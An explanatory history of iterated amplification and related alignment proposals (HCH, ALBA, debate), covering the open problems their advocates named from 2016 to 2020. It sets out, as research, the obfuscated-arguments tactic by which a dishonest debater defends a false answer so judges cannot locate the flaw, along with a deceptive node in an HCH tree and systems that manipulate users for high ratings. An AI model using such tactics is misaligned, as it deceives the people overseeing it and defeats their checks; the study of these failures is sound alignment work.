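# The problems that advocates of iterated amplification said they had not solved, 2016 to 2020

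## How iterated amplification is meant to work

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that no person can check. Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI, developed it from 2016 onwards. Other writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, usually abbreviated to IDA. It is a proposal in AI alignment, which Christiano defines as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. At the start of training, a person supervises a weak AI system. As the system improves, the person takes on copies of it as assistants, and this team supervises the next, slightly stronger version. Christiano hopes that the team stays ahead of the system it is training in each round, and that the final system is both very capable and still aligned. Between 2016 and 2020, he and others who favoured the proposal wrote at length about what it still lacked.

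### The missing training signal

Machine learning needs some way to score what a system does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that score can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go. No program can compute whether a car is driving "well", but a person can demonstrate good driving or judge an attempt, and developers can train a system on those demonstrations and judgements. Neither method works for economic policy, scientific research or the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks alone or take in enough of the material to tell good work from bad. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

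Their running example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could train a model to imitate human opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available. They could also wait to see how each system performs, but each data point would then take ten years to collect. In practice people use a proxy, something they can measure soon that tends to correlate with what they care about, typically user satisfaction ratings. A system that optimises hard for ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high scores. Human feedback has the same weakness when people can't tell whether the work is good, because training then rewards work that looks good to them.

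### One round of training

H is the human and A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. Suppose someone asks H which of two transit designs is better. H asks one copy of A[n] to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total costs, and a third to search for risks. H reads the three answers, decides how to weigh savings against worse service, and writes a conclusion. H and the copies form the amplified system, Amplify(H, A[n]). It is slower and costs more to run than a single copy of A[n], but it should give better answers.

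Developers then collect many questions together with the amplified system's final answers, and train a model to go straight from the question to the answer. This is distillation, and the new model is A[n+1]:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the next round, H can hand over the whole comparison of costs as one subquestion and get back in a single step the kind of answer that previously took a team. The gain in each round can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the amplified system still gives a useful training signal. Once trained, the model doesn't have to divide the task as the human did, and may reach its answers by a quite different route.

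The method's power is supposed to come from the rapid growth of the group it imitates. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions and that A[0] knows nothing. Then A[1] imitates one person working alone, and A[2] imitates a person with three such helpers, or four people in all. If S(n) is the number of people whose joint work A[n] imitates, then S(n+1) = 1 + 3S(n), so S(n) = (3ⁿ − 1)/2. That is 13 people after three rounds and 29,524 after ten. This calculation optimistically assumes that distillation loses nothing. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) includes the loss. In its model, amplification raises ability from X to X + a, distillation then lowers it by d, and a round is worth running only if a is larger than d.

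The division into rounds is partly a way to simplify the explanation. In the 2018 implementation, all the steps run in parallel. The human answers questions with the current model's help, while a second model, H′, learns to predict which subquestions the human asks and how the human combines the answers. The main model trains on answers that H′ produces in the human's place, which reduces the human labour needed. The human remains necessary because nothing outside the process defines a good answer. For example, the main model can learn what counts as a good transit system only through the way the human weighs one subanswer against another.

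Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems. In one of them, the model sees a permutation of up to 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after k applications. To find the result of 2k applications, it can ask for the result of k, then ask again from there. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and divided the problems. The model learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing algorithm per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. So the loop can be stable without any outside measure of success, at least when somebody already knows how to divide the problem. The researchers wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans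 can decompose interesting real world tasks". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as still in its "very early stages".

In the experiments, distillation meant training the model to predict the amplified system's output. The other main option is to have the amplified system judge the new agent's behaviour and to train the agent to earn its approval. In both cases the amplified system provides the training signal and is called the overseer. Christiano told Nguyen that he preferred to distil by maximising the overseer's approval, and the choice of method matters for several of the problems he left open.

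### HCH, the idealised limit

If the loop ran forever and every distillation were perfect, the result would be what Christiano named HCH in January 2016. Imagine a person with access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as that same person would answer it if they had access to the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the definition is circular in the same way as the name:

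HCH(Q) = H's answer to Q, when H may put questions to HCH

Nobody can build this ideal system, but it is useful as a target because it specifies what a good answer would be without anyone having to write down a goal or a list of values. Christiano thought it was the best precise definition then available of a person's considered judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems. Any version that can be built replaces the perfect imitation with a learning algorithm's attempt at it, so it can be no more capable than the algorithm. He did not know whether it would even be as capable. He also noticed that a person who declines to act on reasoning they can't follow keeps the system closer to their own interests but makes it weaker.

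### ALBA and the argument by induction

Christiano's first explicit design of this kind was ALBA (February 2016), which uses the loop above with reinforcement learning as the distillation step. A human scores the actions of a first agent, and training pushes the agent towards actions that score well. Many calls to that agent together form a stronger overseer, which scores the actions of a second agent, and the process repeats. Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, presents a more general outline with three interchangeable parts: a method of learning rewards from an overseer, a method of amplification, and a method of making the trained agent robust, so that it stays harmless on inputs unlike those in its training.

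The case for ALBA is structured like a mathematical induction. The base case is the human, who is trivially aligned with themselves. The bootstrapping lemma covers amplification: if an agent is aligned, then a system made of many calls to it is also aligned, and is more capable than the agent. The oversight lemma covers distillation: if an overseer is aligned and is more capable than the agent it trains, then that agent is also aligned. Together, the lemmas imply that alignment passes from the human to A[1], then to the amplified A[1], then to A[2], and on to systems far beyond human ability.

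The two lemmas depend on each other. An agent smarter than its overseer could find behaviour that looks good to the overseer but isn't, which is the same problem that satisfaction ratings have. The oversight lemma therefore holds only if the overseer is smarter than the agent, which the bootstrapping lemma ensures. A round can lose some capability in distillation as long as amplification has added more, but the argument has no step that restores lost alignment.

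Christiano called both lemmas informal, and "aligned" had no formal definition that a proof could use. His clearest early statement about where the weakness lay concerns the amplification half. In *Capability amplification*, a reissue of an older post, Christiano (2019) judged the problem of making an agent more capable by combining copies of it to be "less tractable than the other research problems" he had outlined. He later said the scheme appealed to him because it split alignment into two problems that each looked easier than the whole, though he expected at least one of them to end up containing almost all of the difficulty.

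In the preface to the 2018 sequence, Christiano called iterated amplification "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but said it was the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests. More than two years later, a reader asked him whether iterated amplification was still being pursued or he had moved on. He replied that it remained a plausible way to train superhuman systems but was "still not really fleshed out".

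### Cotra's summary

Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained the scheme in a short guest post on Christiano's blog. *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018) linked to it from the discussion site LessWrong on 5 March 2018. The Alignment Forum sequence later reprinted Cotra's post.

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, starts from a trade-off between capability and alignment. Suppose a developer wants an AI personal assistant better than any human one. Broad training methods reward the system for the eventual consequences of its actions, or have it infer its users' deepest long-term values. A system trained this way can discover strategies that no human assistant would think of. But it will also optimise for something slightly different from what its users want, because nobody can specify everything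 they care about, and optimising for an almost correct standard may lead to disaster. Narrow methods train the system to copy an expert, to infer near-term aims, or to take steps that a person finds reasonable one at a time. These methods keep the system within the range of known human behaviour, which reduces the risk of misalignment without removing it but also limits what the system can do. Cotra asks how to get from agents that narrowly replicate people to an agent much more capable than the best people.

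Cotra's answer is to use only narrow learning methods and to get the extra ability from amplification. H trains A[0] to do a personal assistant's work as H would do it. A[0] produces no ideas that H lacks, but it runs faster and in many copies. One copy can find a time for the weekly team meeting while another orders the client's lunch and another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. Each copy makes small decisions as a human assistant would, so Cotra writes that "we can hope" the team as a whole preserves alignment. A narrow method then trains A[1] to reproduce the team's results quickly. Because this method introduces no new behaviour, she hopes that this step preserves alignment too.

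Cotra illustrates the capability side with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to look further ahead and choose better moves, and the network is then trained to predict those choices. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. Cotra notes that the search is a simple algorithm and it is clear why it improves on the network's first guesses, whereas amplification in Christiano's scheme is an interactive process that depends on human decisions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei add the other large difference, which is that the rules of Go determine who has won.

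Cotra then lists three properties that seem to her necessary for the scheme to work, though probably not sufficient. The first two are that distillation and amplification each robustly preserve alignment. The third is that at least some human experts can amplify themselves to arbitrarily high capability. This requires a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, enough memory and equally intelligent assistants can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. The third condition requires much more than the bootstrapping lemma does. It rules out a ceiling on capability, whereas improvement in every round does not, because the improvements can shrink. She reports that Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on this condition and on whether amplification preserves alignment. She thinks it reasonable to expect that the finished system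 would cost about as much to run as its rivals, since it is just another trained model, but she leaves open whether anyone could afford to train it.

Cotra's summary assumes that A[0] reaches nearly human level, which she says takes a far more powerful kind of imitation learning than existed. A reader commented under the reprint that this assumption was misleading, citing an exchange in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it, and said that neither version of the post had changed. In the 2018 experiments, the first agent answers at random and the overseer at first works without useful help. An objection to the nearly human A[0] therefore applies to Cotra's illustration but not to the loop itself.

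### The main texts, 2016 to 2020

- 29 January 2016: Christiano defines HCH in "Humans Consulting HCH".
- February 2016: Christiano sets out ALBA.
- By 5 March 2018: Cotra's summary, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification".
- October 2018: Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei publish the paper with the toy experiments, and OpenAI announces the work on the 22nd.
- 29 October 2018 to February 2019: the Alignment Forum sequence, 23 entries with the preface. Christiano posted all of them except Cotra's summary and "Factored Cognition", by Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought.
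- 15 August 2020: Nguyen's overview, written in the summer of 2019. Christiano reviewed the first third to half of it, and his corrections stand in the text.

The sequence republished several older blog posts, so a post dated 2018 or 2019 can contain a concession that Christiano had made years earlier.

Most of those concessions concern one of the two lemmas. The bootstrapping lemma holds only if hard tasks can be divided into pieces that weaker agents can handle (capability amplification), rare errors don't build up over the rounds (reliability amplification), and few inputs mislead every copy at once (security amplification). The oversight lemma holds only if the overseer has access to what its student has noticed (informed oversight), the student behaves acceptably on the worst inputs it could meet (worst-case performance), and the training method overcomes the limits of imitating people.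 Both lemmas also require a definite property for each round to preserve. Christiano proposed corrigibility, a disposition to keep operators informed and able to correct the system.

Critics argue that the scheme moves the hard part of alignment into these subproblems, so assuming they can be solved means assuming most of what was in question. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks his proposals are "just obscuring the core difficulties of alignment", while Christiano is not yet convinced that there is a deep core difficulty.

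## Whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces

The bootstrapping lemma requires a team of agents to do better than any one of its members. Companies and research groups routinely do this, but in Christiano's scheme each agent works only for a short time, remembers nothing afterwards and may see only part of the problem. The team must still end up with abilities that no member has. Alignment researchers call the assumption that this is possible factored cognition, and Ought studied it under that name.

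According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2018 experiments, the assumption is that a person who can't do a whole task can still identify its parts and can do the smallest ones unaided. To defend a computer network, for example, a person might separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. They would keep dividing the task until they reached questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

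### Capability amplification and obstructions

Christiano turned the assumption into a research problem in October 2016. He uses "policy" to mean a mapping from inputs to outputs that fully describes how an agent behaves. Capability amplification is the problem of using a policy A to implement a better policy, A⁺. Whoever implements A⁺ may run any number of copies of A, let them talk to each other, use other tools, and think about the problem personally. Efficiency hardly matters, and Christiano supposes that A takes one second and A⁺ may take a day, which is enough time for 86,400 calls to A in sequence, and more if they run in parallel.

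His example is a question-answering system that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system could supply all the facts but not combine them, so the person and the system together were more capable than the system alone.

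"Better" has a deliberately thin definition. A ⪰ B means that we would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we expect to arise. Nobody has to write down what good behaviour consists of, and this was the attraction for Christiano, who thought capability amplification the most plausible way to define the goals of a powerful AI system. The definition then extends to many rounds. A policy C is reachable from A if

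A⁺ ⪰ C, or some intermediate policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

Ideally every policy would be reachable from ∅, the policy that does nothing. Since ∅ provides no help, ∅⁺ is what a person can do alone within the time limit. ∅⁺⁺ is what the person can do with helpers that act according to ∅⁺, and so on. Under mild assumptions the sequence converges to a limit that closely resembles HCH, so the scheme can't do anything that this limit can't.

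Christiano asked other researchers to look for such failures, which he called obstructions. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that amplifying a policy in the lower set never produces one as good as any policy in the upper set. If amplification cannot reach some policy, an obstruction must exist. He wanted people to invent better amplification methods and find harder obstructions until a method matched an obstruction, showing that the method reached as far as possible.

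He described one obstruction himself. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a value of f is to read the string to the person at one bit per second and hear the answer. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can read out a string longer than N bits. A policy that already knows f for strings up to length N therefore can't learn any more of f, however many rounds of amplification follow.

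A random function matters to nobody, but human values might pose the same problem, because even the cleverest questioner may not be able to learn what someone values in a day. Christiano accepted that this could be a real obstacle but did not think it was an important one. He thought an agent with only a basic grasp of human preferences could still keep up with its competitors, stay under human control and learn the rest later. Until then, it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things, which he considered a drawback but not a catastrophe.

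Christiano was less comfortable with another case, in which many copies of a person who has never studied calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, each working for one day at a time. The natural approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach general relativity in a day to someone who doesn't know calculus. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said, "This sounds like a hard problem." He thought the most interesting obstruction to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy, and said that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address it.

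The post describes increasingly elaborate ways to organise the copies. In the simplest, one copy writes a hint for another. In the next, a leader may put questions to any number of subagents. Then the subagents may create their own subagents and pass each other pointers to further agents, which lets them exchange messages of any length. In the last, they also share a large external memory and can run programs on it. In a later note, he names meta-execution, a formal version of this last arrangement, as his best current proposal. He does not explain how the copies would write the textbook under any of these designs.

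Christiano thought capability amplification should be easier than alignment as a whole because the starting policy is only slightly too weak and the resulting policy is allowed to be extremely inefficient. But he acknowledged that these advantages might be insignificant, and that the problem "may effectively be a restatement of the original problem". A reader of the reissued post argued that the first advantage is worth little by itself, because anyone who could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one could start from a neural network with random weights, repeat the operation, and solve the entire problem. The reader put more hope in the second advantage, and expected that a person thinking for a very long time could outperform today's humans. The textbook case concerns whether this also holds when the long time consists of many separate days.

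### Inventing Hessian-free optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the best-known obstruction in March 2018, after Christiano challenged him to name a bottleneck that the scheme couldn't get past. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that is clever but has learned little mathematics. Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic, can understand algebra by the evening, and then stops for good. He asked how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

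It helps to see what they would have to invent. Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ so as to reduce an error f(θ). The ordinary method follows the gradient g, which gives the slope of the error in each direction. A second-order method also takes account of how the slope itself changes, and estimates the effect of a step p as

f(θ + p) ≈ f(θ) + gᵀp + ½pᵀBp,

where B, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. Under this estimate the best step is the solution of Bp = −g. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to handle directly. The trick is that one never needs the table itself, only its product with particular vectors v, and two gradients are enough to approximate such a product:

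Bv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε, for a small number ε.

An iterative procedure then builds the step p from these products. To understand why this works, a person has to keep slopes, curvature and systems of equations in mind at the same time.

Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no everyday equivalent. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would enable someone who doesn't know calculus to work through the design of a training method. He also thought such a person would be very unlikely to come up with that metaphor. The example is close to Christiano's textbook case, except that the agents have to discover the theory rather than explain it.

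He saw only two possibilities. Either an agent would come to understand the method, which the time limit rules out, or the agents would carry out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. He compared the agents in the second case to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. That case would count as a success if only capability mattered, but the intelligence would belong to the program, and someone would have to explain where the program came from and what its goal was.

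He accepted that the difficulty shrinks if the agents live longer, and said that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But as he understood the scheme, training needs so many examples of human work that each can last only about a day, and the first agents would be less able than Christiano, perhaps less able than an average person. He wasn't sure that a system of such people, each living for one day, would even invent the wheel.

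Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an unlimited time. He didn't find this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even if each had only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. In this reply he stated the assumption more than he argued for it, and he didn't explain how the algebra students would proceed.

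### Whether alignment passes from the parts to the whole

Yudkowsky's second argument applies even if the agents succeed. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that people outside receive sensible Chinese replies. Searle concluded that following such rules doesn't amount to understanding. Yudkowsky argued instead that the system as a whole may well understand Chinese although the man doesn't, which is why the man can't make it order the food he would like.

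The same could happen to the good intentions of the agents in an amplified system. If kind and honest people operate the parts of a large machine and none of them can see what it is doing, their kindness has no effect on what it does. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when to do so. People who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether a system is using it for good or bad ends. On this view, an agent's alignment covers only what the agent understands, so the principle that a system of aligned parts is aligned is false as stated. Yudkowsky asked which narrower principle Christiano meant to rely on.

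He rejected the comparison with AlphaGo Zero for a related reason. In Go, the rules always supply an outside standard that keeps the training on course. He described a version without that standard, in which a network picks somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, let it run for another 200, and train again on the result. If the original network stops improving after a certain number of steps, further training gains nothing from it, and no outside signal would show that play had stopped improving. The process can go only as far as the original agent would have gone if it ran forever. For the people in Christiano's scheme, the equivalent requirement is Cotra's third condition, that human experts can amplify themselves without limit.

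Christiano replied that his case had never relied on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment was caused by some process inside the system that optimises for the wrong thing. His plan was to build weak agents that do no such harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing it, and repeat. This is the narrower principle that Yudkowsky had asked for, and it makes the argument depend on how the agents are combined rather than on their intentions.

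Christiano also conceded that aligned agents using a bad method can set up an optimisation process that isn't aligned, which brings back the original problem. In an example Yudkowsky had given, the team runs a search for whatever output its own members rate most highly, and a powerful enough search would find outputs that fool them. The algebra students could perhaps find a working training method through a blind search of this sort, so the question is whether they could find one without it. Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle this by testing simple tasks on which their expectations differed. The Hessian-free case itself could not be the test, because inventing a new algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that seemed to him harder.

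Harmful optimisation can also start without anyone setting it up. A person far down in the HCH tree might ignore the question and instead send back a message that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is persuasive, each person passes it on to the one above, whether or not it is true. An exponentially large tree gives such messages many chances to arise. Christiano discussed this kind of danger in a 2019 post on consequentialism (choosing actions for their effects) within HCH. He hoped that a property he called universality would protect against it. A universal system is better informed as a whole than any simpler computation, including one that is trying to trick it. Universality itself depends on how well decomposition works, because the system gets its information only by putting small pieces together.

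### What the toy experiments tested

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five toy problems, each with a known rule for dividing it. The table lists each problem, its rule, and the number of times the researchers had to call the rule during training.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications? | Find the result of half as many, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
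| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x in a list of definitions? | Find the two variables that define x, then combine their values | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the part of a graph that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step, ask how far it is from there, then add one | 24,000 |
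| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the sums | 10,000 |

The rules are simple but slow to follow by hand. A pattern with six wildcards stands for 64 strings, and the last rule needs 63 separate additions to cover them. The model learned to give the total directly. For the simplest questions, such as the definition of a single variable, the dividing program received the correct answer without consulting the model. The model therefore got these facts from outside and had to learn how they fit together. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever the model predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers correctly.

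The researchers also tracked accuracy at each level of the permutation task. The model always did slightly worse than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system did slightly worse at each level than the model did at the level below, because each correct answer depends on several correct answers from that lower level. The gaps were small enough that the model still learned all the levels.

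The results have little bearing on Yudkowsky's example, because the researchers had already solved the part on which his agents get stuck. The full version of the rule for shortest paths, for instance, compares the distances of two candidates for the first step, one of which may be a random neighbour, and keeps the closer one, so that guesses which begin as random improve over time. Somebody who understands paths and distances designed that rule. For the general relativity textbook, people who don't understand the subject would have to write a rule of this kind.

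Christiano and colleagues listed further simplifications. They chose problems with computable answers so that they could check the results, although the method is meant for problems without them. They also needed a starting set of questions broad enough to include every subquestion that might come up. They could write this set down for the toy tasks, but in a realistic setting the designer would have to construct it, and nobody can easily list in advance the subquestions needed to reach an unknown theory.

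They expected real tasks to divide because they thought the copies would be easier to manage than a human team. The copies can take turns, so they can handle tasks that can't be done in parallel. Each is trained only to solve the problem it receives, which removes office politics and conflicting interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these handicaps, so the comparison is a fair reason to expect some improvement from teamwork. But the members of a successful organisation have usually spent years learning their subject and can talk to one another for months, which the one-day limit rules out. The paper notes that dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". The trained model can treat the problem as a whole, but only after the team has produced good answers for it to learn from.

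### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Research on debate provided evidence about people working in ordinary language. In debate, a related proposal that Christiano also helped to develop, two AI systems propose different answers and criticise each other's, and a human judge picks the winner. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, compared it with iterated amplification, which passes subtasks to a trained model, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). In both methods, the correct answer rests on a huge tree of small steps, and the method has to establish that the tree is sound without having a person read all of it.

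In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which human debaters argued about physics questions before human judges. The judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could think clearly but would depend on the debaters for the physics. In each round, both sides stated their claims and objected to the other's, and the debate then narrowed to one disputed claim. This repeated until the claim was small enough for the judge to decide.

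Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers blocked most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The researchers fixed this by letting the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what was said afterward. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

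One tactic survived every repair. Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated arguments problem, and the dishonest debater proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take the false answer that you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the claim has enough substance to support your answer if you are allowed to assume it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
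4. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it, and then defend each of these two statements in the same way.

After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater never needs to know which assumptions are false.

Formal logic shows why the flaw becomes so hard to find. Let F be the false statement, and let A be a statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims A, and also that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but which one depends on whether A is true. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both claims hold if A is true. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. The debater can divide "A implies F" in the same way. Each new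 level doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After d levels there are 2ᵈ claims, so a judge who checks a single claim at random finds the error with probability 1/2ᵈ, which is about one in a thousand at ten levels and one in a million at twenty.

An honest expert who knows that F is false is hardly better off than the judge, because the expert is certain that the argument contains a mistake but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller ones that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors because there are none below some size X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is wrong, but would need to factor the number to say reliably which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge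 might learn to distrust arguments of this form, whereas the form of the physics arguments gave the judge no reason to distrust them.

The tactic is so damaging because honest arguments can look the same. Two honest argument trees from the experiments had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree written out. At the ends of the branches, the two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96 per cent likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. This difference matters because an argument that needs 30 independent claims to be true has a 29 per cent chance of being right if each claim is 96 per cent likely, and a 74 per cent chance if each is 99 per cent likely. The honest debater says that a mistake is unlikely, and the dishonest one says that there is probably one somewhere. Every claim that the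 judge checks in the honest tree is correct, but so is almost every claim in the dishonest tree.

The difficulty is partly that experts may know things that do not divide into small steps other people can check. A physicist may know an answer from long experience of which approaches work, but a judge who needs each step spelled out cannot use that experience. The physicist must then build an argument unlike the reasoning that led to the answer, and may be unable to spot errors in arguments of that form. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson, to the same standard, in a reasonable time.

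The original work on debate showed that, in theory, a judge with limited time can supervise all problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check. A reader suggested that both sides first write out their complete arguments, so that the other could quote from them. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough, which still limits debate to MA.

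Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, and Barnes and Christiano claimed only to have found that people could often produce such arguments in natural language. As far as they could tell, the tactic worked for every question they had studied, but those questions were all about physics, and they hadn't systematically tested whether fresh experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The formal construction doesn't depend on physics, however, and they had no remedy for it.

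The consequence for iterated amplification is similar, although there is no dishonest opponent. Barnes and Christiano had written that the problem might limit both methods. When a reader asked how, a short reply under their post said that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions that the model can't answer. The tree still returns a result. People can't always tell a bad tree with a wrong answer from a good tree with a right one without unpacking the whole tree, and the next agent would be trained on the wrong answer just as it would on the right one. The reply promised a fuller post. A later reader couldn't find it, and asked whether this problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification seemed to have declined so much.

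This difficulty differs from Yudkowsky's. His agents don't know how to divide the problem at all, whereas people in the physics debates divided problems easily, but a worthless division looked as good as a sound one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a person can rely on a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They thought researchers could make progress by finding either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably notice flaws, or reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion step by step.

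### Prover-estimator debate

Later theoretical work took the first route. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) starts from the gap between an argument that an AI system can follow and the version that a human can judge. Even when the AI's version is short, the human's version can be too long for the AI to write out. A practical method must therefore use the short version as a guide and explore only a few branches of the long one, but the natural ways of doing this run into the problem of obfuscated arguments.

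In 2025 researchers proposed a set of rules called prover-estimator debate to deal with this. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and no longer has to point to the faulty one. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the debate moves to that claim. If a false argument has a thousand steps and a single error that neither side can locate, the honest estimator can rate every step as slightly less than certain, so that the conclusion comes out as false. To win, the prover would have to know better than the estimator which steps are sound, which it doesn't in an obfuscated argument.

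The proof depends on a condition called stability. A true claim is sure to win only if the prover can find an argument for it whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the steps shift slightly. The new rules protect the judge against false conclusions but leave some true ones without a defence. The honest physics arguments of 2020 appear to fail this condition, because their conclusions could depend on the difference between 96 and 99 per cent. Barnes and Christiano had already listed robust arguments among those a judge can trust, and the new work shows how to use them when they are too long to read.

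Its readers disagreed about how much had changed. One admired the proof but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide tasks, and wanted more experiments. Another replied that protection against false conclusions was news to most people who had worried about the problem, and asked whether the objection was that the honest estimator's strategy, though efficient on paper, might still require too many resources in practice. That reader thought the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to train with it, because language models already apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to problems that are harder to check.

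## Small error rates that grow with each round

Even if people find a sound way to divide a task, each piece goes to an agent that occasionally fails, and one bad piece can ruin the whole answer. Christiano conceded this on 20 October 2016, soon after he set out capability amplification. He wrote that combining agents "in a naive way" makes the result less reliable than its parts. In his example, the combination is bad 10 per cent of the time.

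Suppose each call to an agent fails with probability ε, failures are independent, and a single failure spoils the answer. A team that makes m calls then fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is 1 per cent, a team that makes ten calls fails 9.6 per cent of the time. Distillation passes this failure rate on to the next agent, so a team that makes ten calls to that agent fails 63 per cent of the time. After a third round the failure rate is above 99.99 per cent. Starting with a better agent only delays this, since even one that fails once in a million calls leads to a 63 per cent failure rate after six rounds.

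The February 2016 description of ALBA included a warning that rare mistakes at the bottom of the hierarchy spread upwards. The inductive argument for ALBA cannot account for this, because it assumes an agent is either aligned or not. If the agents are aligned only 99 per cent of the time, the bootstrapping lemma must specify how much of that 99 per cent is preserved.

The method of distillation affects how serious the problem is. When the new agent imitates the overseer, it also imitates the overseer's failures, and Christiano thought that a way to restore reliability was "completely necessary" in that case. Training on the overseer's approval gives some protection. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, its failures shift the average score of any action by at most 0.01. A terrible action still scores far below a good one, so an agent that maximises the average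 score avoids it. But real training doesn't find the exact maximum, so the agent may keep a small chance of making a bad decision, and the next amplification multiplies that chance.

### Three agents and a vote

Christiano called the missing step reliability amplification. It uses many copies of a policy that usually works to implement a similarly capable policy that fails much less often. He models an unreliable agent as a random draw that produces a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. A benign agent must behave well on every input, so failure in this model depends on which agent is drawn, not on the input. Inputs on which almost every agent fails are a separate problem.

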